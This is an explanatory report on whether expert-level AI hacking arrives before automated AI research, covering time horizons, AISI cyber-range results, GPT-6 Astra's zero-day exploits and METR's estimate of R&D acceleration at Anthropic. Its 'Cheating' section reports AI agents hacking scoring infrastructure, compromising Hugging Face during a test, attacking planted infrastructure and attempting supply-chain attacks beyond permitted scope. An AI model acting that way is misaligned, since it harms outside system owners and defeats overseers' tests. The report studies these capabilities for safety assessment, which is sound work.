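# Does expert-level AI hacking arrive before automated AI research, and why does the order matter?

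## What would it mean for AI hacking to arrive before automated AI research?

AI systems are becoming able to do two kinds of skilled work that AI companies and governments watch closely. The first is hacking, which means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to get in. The second is AI research and development (AI R&D), the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The question is which one AI will do as well as human experts first, and how long the other will take to follow.

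The order matters because whichever ability arrives first changes the conditions in which the other arrives. If expert-level hacking comes first, defenders face it while human researchers still set the pace of AI progress, and they have whatever time that pace allows to repair their software. If automated research comes first, strong hacking ability might be one of many products of a research process already moving too fast for outsiders to follow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that faster AI research could produce offensive abilities before the defences against them, or the reverse, and that some abilities, such as spotting flaws in software, serve both sides.

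Which comes first depends on how good the hacking must be and how much of AI research must be automated. If solving a student's security exercise counts as hacking, but automating research means replacing the scientist, then hacking is far ahead. The order reverses if writing a scientist's code counts as automating research and hacking means beating the world's best hackers.

### What attackers and researchers do

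An attack on an organisation's network usually begins with a search for a weakness, such as a programming mistake, a careless setting or a reused password. The attacker then exploits that weakness to gain control they should not have, such as the ability to run a program on someone else's machine. The first machine seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker moves through the network, gathering access rights, until they reach the data or controls they want. Finding a new flaw in well-tested software takes deep knowledge of how programs fail, while crossing a network takes patience, good records and a readiness to back out of dead ends, so a person can be strong at one and mediocre at the other.

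An AI researcher starts with an idea, such as that a different mix of training text would make a model better at arithmetic. According to Chan and colleagues, the researcher then designs an experiment, which includes writing the code and collecting the data, runs it, and analyses the results, which suggest new ideas. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but it can also mean spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and improvising a good deal when something goes wrong.

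*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the same work between research engineers and research scientists. The report came out of a July 2025 expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing and build datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, choose among ideas, allocate scarce computing power and interpret unexpected results. The scientists' work depends heavily on research judgement, also called research taste, which is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, design informative experiments and read unclear results.

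Toner and colleagues also rank research tasks by how hard they seem to automate, from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for ideas or strategy. They warn that evidence about the hardest tasks may remain scarce until shortly before full automation.

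### Two ladders of milestones

The table below breaks each ability into four milestones, with the easiest at the top.

| Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|
| Solves exercises, such as capture-the-flag tasks, in which retrieving a hidden string proves success | Writes most of the code at an AI company |
| Completes an attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, from first entry to final goal | Measurably accelerates AI progress |
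| Finds and exploits zero-days, weaknesses unknown to those who could fix them, in hardened systems | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Outperforms the best human teams | Replaces the research staff |

Entries in the same row are not equally difficult, and a model need not reach the rows in order. A model might find zero-days in one kind of program and still fail to navigate a large simulated network. Using AI to write most of the code also doesn't necessarily speed up the work. Toner and colleagues point to a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down.

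The columns also differ in that every hacking milestone is something a model does, which a tester with the right equipment can observe, while most of the research milestones are effects on a whole organisation. To show that AI has doubled the pace of progress, someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without it, using data that companies mostly keep private. Evidence of hacking ability will therefore tend to appear sooner than evidence of research ability, even if the abilities arrive together, which is a reason for some caution about any claim that hacking came first.

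Expert-level hacking means finding and exploiting weaknesses in well-defended systems, unaided, about as well as skilled professionals do, so it corresponds to the zero-day milestone. The natural comparison is AI replacing the research staff, since only then does it do the researcher's whole job. But doubling the pace of research progress is a serious alternative bar, and one company may already have reached it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who uses that bar could reasonably conclude that the two abilities arrived close together, while someone who requires AI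 to replace the staff would conclude that hacking came first and automated research has yet to arrive.

### Acceleration and automation

Much of the confusion comes from the word "automation". Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research, and reserve "full automation" for a process that AI systems drive from end to end. They chose the broad meaning because the contributions of people and AI systems are hard to separate. That meaning suits a survey of the field, but it works less well for deciding which comes first, because it counts even a coding assistant that saves one engineer an afternoon. By that definition, automated research arrived years ago.

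AI R&D acceleration is different from full AI R&D automation. Acceleration is how many times faster a company makes progress with AI help than without it. If AI help lets a company make two years' progress in one year, the acceleration is two. Full automation means that AI can do all AI research at least as well as the human staff, who are no longer needed for it.

Measuring how much AI progress has accelerated requires a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which surveyed forecasters, defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. METR still saw signs that some participants had understood the term differently.

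AI can greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most five times faster. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, is one of the patterns that Toner and colleagues consider for the future of AI research. In another, which they call the expanding pie, humans keep discovering that progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may then be very rapid while people remain central to it. Conversely, AI could take over most of the work but run short of computing power for experiments, so that progress levels off.

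METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized its argument for, among other things, overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also distinguishes AI soon automating all of AI research from progress then accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic moved Davidson strongly towards expecting the first and only moderately towards the second.

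A third quantity, labour uplift, is often mistaken for acceleration. It is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now produce with it. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt guesses that a threefold labour uplift speeds up overall AI progress by only about 1.6 times. The estimate assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from software research and the rest from other sources, chiefly more hardware. Tripling the labour would triple the speed of the software part, but a shortage of computing power for experiments removes a quarter of the gain, so that part speeds up only 2.5 times. Overall progress is then 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 times as fast. For a tenfold uplift, Greenblatt guesses about 3.2. These inputs are rough, but the arithmetic shows how engineers can truthfully report working three times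 faster while their company's progress speeds up by much less.

### How models learn from checkable tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model towards attempts that scored well. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times, so grading has to be cheap, quick and hard to fool. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute reliably, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a model has retrieved the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task.

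A METR researcher wrote in a January 2026 note that anything a program can grade can also become a training exercise. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such exercises. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but that developers find it harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. For the same reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that the faster improvement it measured may not extend to work that is harder to check.

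### The time horizon

Milestones mark progress in large steps, so researchers often use a continuous measure called the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

To measure it, METR collects tasks that a program can score, then pays professionals to attempt them and times their work. The tasks in the original paper took people from about a second to many hours. Picking out a certain type of file from four names took three seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that simulates financial trades took eight hours. Each task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, or an expert estimate where such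 times are missing. METR then runs the model on every task several times and records whether it succeeds each time.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the probability that the model succeeds at it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is the drop in the log-odds each time the task doubles in length. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve that falls from near 1 to near 0. When p is 50%, the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

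An invented model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, with time measured in minutes, has a 50% time horizon of 2^(α/β) = 2⁶ = 64 minutes. On a 16-minute task, its log-odds of success are 3.6 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, which gives a 77% chance. On a 256-minute task (just over four hours), they are −1.2, which gives a 23% chance. Its 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues also found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

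The horizon describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as how long a model can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as a one-hour task. The human in the comparison is a capable newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

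Individual time horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Tenfold increases in the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

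Time horizons for hacking and research are hard to compare, mainly because a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks mix software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The research tasks also come mostly from the engineering side of research. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, with points for features such as novelty or a changing environment. No task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, although they improved about as fast on them as on tidier ones. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, which narrows the gap between the test tasks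 and real research.

A model with a ten-hour horizon on both hacking and research engineering tasks could thus be considerably closer to the human expert in one field than in the other. Neither horizon converts directly into AI R&D acceleration. According to the January METR note, that would also require knowing how long people spend instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its work.

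## How good is AI at hacking now?

The fullest public record of AI hacking ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. AISI started in 2023 by questioning chatbots about hacking. As models became too good for its tests, it moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then to whole simulated networks. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

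### Exercises and a weakly defended network

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels of difficulty, from tasks a technically minded non-expert could manage to expert-level tasks. On the two harder levels, it gave each model about five attempts per task, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and 50 million of them would fill several hundred novels. The budget limits how much work the model can do on each attempt.

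No model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well soon afterwards. In a comparison reported by gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% (a little below AISI's figure), and the slightly older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

A high score on such tasks is weaker evidence of real-world hacking ability than it looks. Each task isolates one skill, and the model can assume there is a flaw to find because someone put it there. An attack on an organisation takes dozens of steps across many machines, so small differences in reliability compound. If an attack takes 32 steps and the attacker gets one try at each, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps will finish about 19% of its attacks, while one that succeeds at 99% will finish about 72%. Real models can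 go back and retry, so the effect is smaller in practice, but two models with similar scores on exercises can still perform very differently on a real network.

AISI's first network of this kind, a cyber range called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a simulated company. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

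GPT-5.5 then finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which covers a later round of testing, gives GPT-5.5 3 of 10. The difference doesn't matter, because a model with a true success rate of 25% will score 2 or 3 out of 10 more than half the time. Ten attempts are therefore too few to tell the two companies' models apart.

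The later round came in May 2026, a month after the first, and included a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* and The Decoder both report that it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The original version's failure on Cooling Tower was less informative than it seemed, because the model got stuck among the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial equipment.

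These results barely put AI on the second rung of the hacking ladder. The Last Ones had a deliberately planted route through it, no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

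### Unknown flaws in hardened software

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model met the threshold for Critical, the top level for hacking in its safety framework, the company's published rules linking dangerous abilities to safeguards. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out Critical for the model. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

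Part of the case rested on Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. According to the security company MindFort, the benchmark contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. To succeed, a model must get real versions of Chrome to run code of its choosing.

Details of old flaws circulate publicly and may have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination that could have inflated its perfect score. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the benchmark with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The fall from 100% could mean that Astra had partly memorized the older flaws, that the newer ones were harder, or both.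 The 39% score is the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw, and it is still striking because writing even one such exploit is specialist work.

More importantly, Astra discovered two undisclosed flaws during the rebuilt test and used them as part of an exploit, although the tasks called for exploits of flaws already disclosed. OpenAI then began reporting the new flaws to the software's maintainers. Contamination can't explain this result, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had published.

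OpenAI also had experts lead tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and linked them into an attack that began when the browser opened a file. The attack broke out of the sandbox, the barrier that separates web content from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

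These results are strong evidence for the third rung, finding and exploiting zero-days in hardened systems. They are less complete evidence for OpenAI's own threshold. The first route to Critical requires many systems and no human intervention, but the published examples cover only one or two browsers and one operating system, and OpenAI did not specify how much the experts steered the model. The second route requires attacking a whole target given only a goal, and breaking a single program, even a well-made one, is only part of that.

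An outside evaluator, Irregular, was also more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's account, though the two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened" or allowed the model different amounts of time and help. When results conflict, a success should usually count for more than a failure, which may only reflect limited resources or a poor set-up. In September, however, all the reported successes came from OpenAI, which was selling the model.

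### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range that bore directly on the dispute. On December 1 it published the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its main difference from The Last Ones is that nobody planted a way in. The designers worked out in advance how an attacker might proceed and had experts review the defences, so that a model would have to find a route the designers did not know about. Zorz (2026) describes the network's construction in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its architecture. The network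 has three separately administered parts, for general business, systems management and research. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the computers.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with standard security-testing tools but no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. To prove it had succeeded, it had to obtain a scrambled version of the chief administrator's password, much like the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task. AISI told the models only this objective and gave them no internet access or human help.

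| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row don't prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Still, this is a different kind of result from three successes in ten on a weakly defended network, and only about seven months separate the two.

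Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are more typical. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take. AISI could not put a precise number on how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

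AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built the range had expected it to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI was also struck that both versions of Astra formed hypotheses about how the defended services behaved, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Some of the change may be due to the ranges themselves, since a model has less reason to invent anything when a network has a planted attack route.

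In Irregular's exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 6 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra on network attacks and 15 behind on vulnerabilities. But on Zero Energy, Astra always succeeded and Sol never did. This is roughly what one would expect if long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. A modest gain on short exercises can therefore hide a large gain in what a model can do to a whole network.

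### How much the set-up helped

Zero Energy was hardened, but the test made the attack easier in several ways, one of them accidental. A mistake in the network's router settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones. Zorz says AISI had meant the attack to begin with taking over the outward-facing machines, but the models could skip that step and reach protected servers directly. In effect, they started partly inside the network, though still without a password.

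So the test gives little evidence of how well models can get in from the internet, the first stage of an attack, and a good deal about what they can do once inside. This limitation matters less where getting in isn't very hard, which is often the case in practice. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from four leading developers reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. An organisation careful enough to build something like Zero Energy would presumably leave fewer such openings. AISI plans to settle how much the starting point matters by testing models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

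Two other departures from normal practice favoured the models. AISI turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. One of these isolates stored login secrets, which intruders usually collect as they move through a network. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they may have had flaws that a well-run company would have fixed by November, but the models couldn't look up those fixes because they had no internet access.

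Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, which made the models' task easier because they had less to search and were less likely to get lost. But the task was also harder in one respect, because the network had no cloud services, no ageing equipment that someone forgot to replace, and no employees to trick into giving away a password. Real attackers depend heavily on all of these.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with an attack, so the results don't show what a member of the public can do with Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limits the most advanced hacking abilities to approved users. Testing with the safeguards off is still the right choice for judging which ability AI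 reaches first, because safeguards restrict who can use an ability without removing it from the model.

### The missing defenders

The most serious objection is that nobody was actively defending the network. Zero Energy had protective software, but no security staff watching for intruders and no person or AI system responding to alarms. A real company's security team can lock accounts, disconnect machines and reset passwords during an attack, so an attack that succeeds every time on an unwatched network might fail most of the time on a watched one. AISI accepts this objection, and its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

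Some evidence suggests that a security team would make a real difference. Irregular tested evasion, the ability to avoid being noticed, separately from other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra was much better at breaking in. The NCSC also thinks that attacks like the one on Zero Energy would probably be detectable, a view it published alongside AISI's results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

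One reply is that an alarm only helps if someone acts on it in time. An attack that takes GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours could start at 6 p.m. and finish by about 9:30 the next morning. A large bank with analysts on duty all night would have plenty of chances to interrupt it, but a company whose two security specialists go home at five would have few.

The models also had no reason to avoid detection. Their instructions mentioned only control of the research machines, and they faced no penalty for being noticed, so the test doesn't show whether they were unable to hide or didn't try. Irregular's evasion score suggests that they were at least partly unable. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects better results with better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide.

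Most organisations are also easier targets than Zero Energy. The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. The objection is therefore strong for well-staffed organisations but much weaker for the rest. It shows that a successful campaign requires more than technical skill, not that the models lack an expert's technical skill. Nobody has yet published a test of those other requirements on a network with people defending it.

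Real-world attacks so far reveal little about what the best models can do. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new and the tools gave attackers nothing they could not already have had. The attackers mostly used cheap models that anyone can download, or access bought from illegal resellers. Their results therefore show what criminals can get hold of, which is much less capable than Astra with its safeguards off.

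### Cheating

Models can also use their hacking skill to cheat on hacking tests. The program that scores a capture-the-flag task checks only whether the model has the hidden string, so a model that breaks into the scoring system and copies the string gets full marks without solving the task.

During a run of ExploitGym, AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack tempting infrastructure deliberately placed within its reach instead of doing its assigned work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which Astra went beyond its permitted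 scope.

Cheating makes scores on individual exercises less trustworthy, and it is a good reason not to rely on small differences, such as 70% versus 75%. It is a much weaker argument that models are poor hackers, because breaking into the infrastructure around a test is itself hacking, sometimes of a real system that its owners were trying to protect.

The distinction between solving a range and cheating on it only partly applies to ranges like Zero Energy. If the designers haven't planted a route that they can check a model against, any path to the goal is legitimate, including one through a mistake in the router. Real networks are full of such mistakes, and an attacker who exploits one isn't cheating. It is still fair to object that the mistake in Zero Energy let the models skip a stage of work that AISI wanted to measure.

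### Which rung AI has reached

The evidence suggests that AI has reached the third rung of the ladder, zero-days in hardened systems, and is therefore capable of expert-level hacking in the technical sense. Two results support this, and each makes up for weaknesses in the other. OpenAI's model found unknown flaws in real, heavily tested software, but OpenAI reported this result about its own model, and it is unclear how much experts were involved. In the test by AISI, a government body, the AI had no human help, but the network was simulated. AISI considers its result evidence for the Critical rating, particularly for the second route to it, which is devising a new attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

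Someone who thinks expert-level hacking must include outwitting a live security team can reasonably say that AI has not shown it yet. Most professional hackers don't have to meet that standard in their daily work, much of which is finding flaws in software or testing networks with their owners' permission. The fourth rung, outperforming the best human teams, remains unproven because these tests compared models with one another, and at most with an estimate of how long a human would need, but never with an elite team.

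GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and never solved Zero Energy, and OpenAI had its evidence on GPT-6 Astra by the start of September, so OpenAI's models reached the third rung in the summer of 2026. Another company's model may have reached it earlier, but AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any other company's models.

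## How much of AI research is automated now?

Most of the evidence on how much AI research is automated has to come from inside the AI companies. The best public evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on the scores Anthropic provided.

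METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail almost everything on it and later ones pass almost everything. To avoid this problem, the index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, which puts models from different years on the same scale. The best ECI scores have tended to rise in a straight line. Epoch AI found that they rose by 14 points per year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) came out. If research speeds up, the scores should rise faster.

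METR estimates that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate includes unreleased models. Scores from public models alone could also be explained by a single leap with Mythos Preview, after which Anthropic returned to its earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

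The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about how difficulty varies among tasks. Changing the assumption about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

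When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph, assuming that Mythos Preview brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend. The trend after the jump was then 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the faster trend began ten weeks later to give researchers time to put the new model to use. These are quick fits to a published graph, but they show that a jump would explain only part of the change.

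| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 times |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The public benchmark data alone would not justify much confidence in that figure, and the team also relied on evidence it could not publish. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR is unsure how far it extends to less tidy work. METR also warns that Anthropic's models increasingly score near the maximum on the benchmarks METR uses.

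### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing its research. Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best ECI score also nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI systems were far too weak then to have caused that acceleration by doing research. Another new method, or a burst of hiring, could have had a similar effect at Anthropic in late 2025.

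METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is less sure about the other possible causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large role at first. By October 2026, however, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

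That guess affects whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The true figure could be higher, because researchers already had some AI help during the earlier period. It could also be lower, because Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration.

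### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what is holding research back. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that finding against the redacted evidence.

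Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up their research, which is plausible. But without those details, outsiders can't tell whether METR weighed the evidence well. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely should not treat it as proof.

Anthropic has disclosed more in private than in public about how much AI speeds up research. Brinsa reports that the company's published August risk report described AI as speeding up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading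 indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome signs of rapid progress. But a twofold acceleration is also a trigger in the company's safety rules, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by July. METR had conflicts of interest too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

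### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than a twofold labour uplift. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from software research, which finds ways to get more ability out of the same hardware. Call the growth from compute c and the growth from software s, so that total progress is c + s. Suppose the total doubles while c stays the same, and software growth rises to s′. Then

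c + s′ = 2(c + s), so s′/s = 2 + c/s

Software research must go 2.5 times as fast if compute used to contribute half as much as software (c/s = 0.5), and three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

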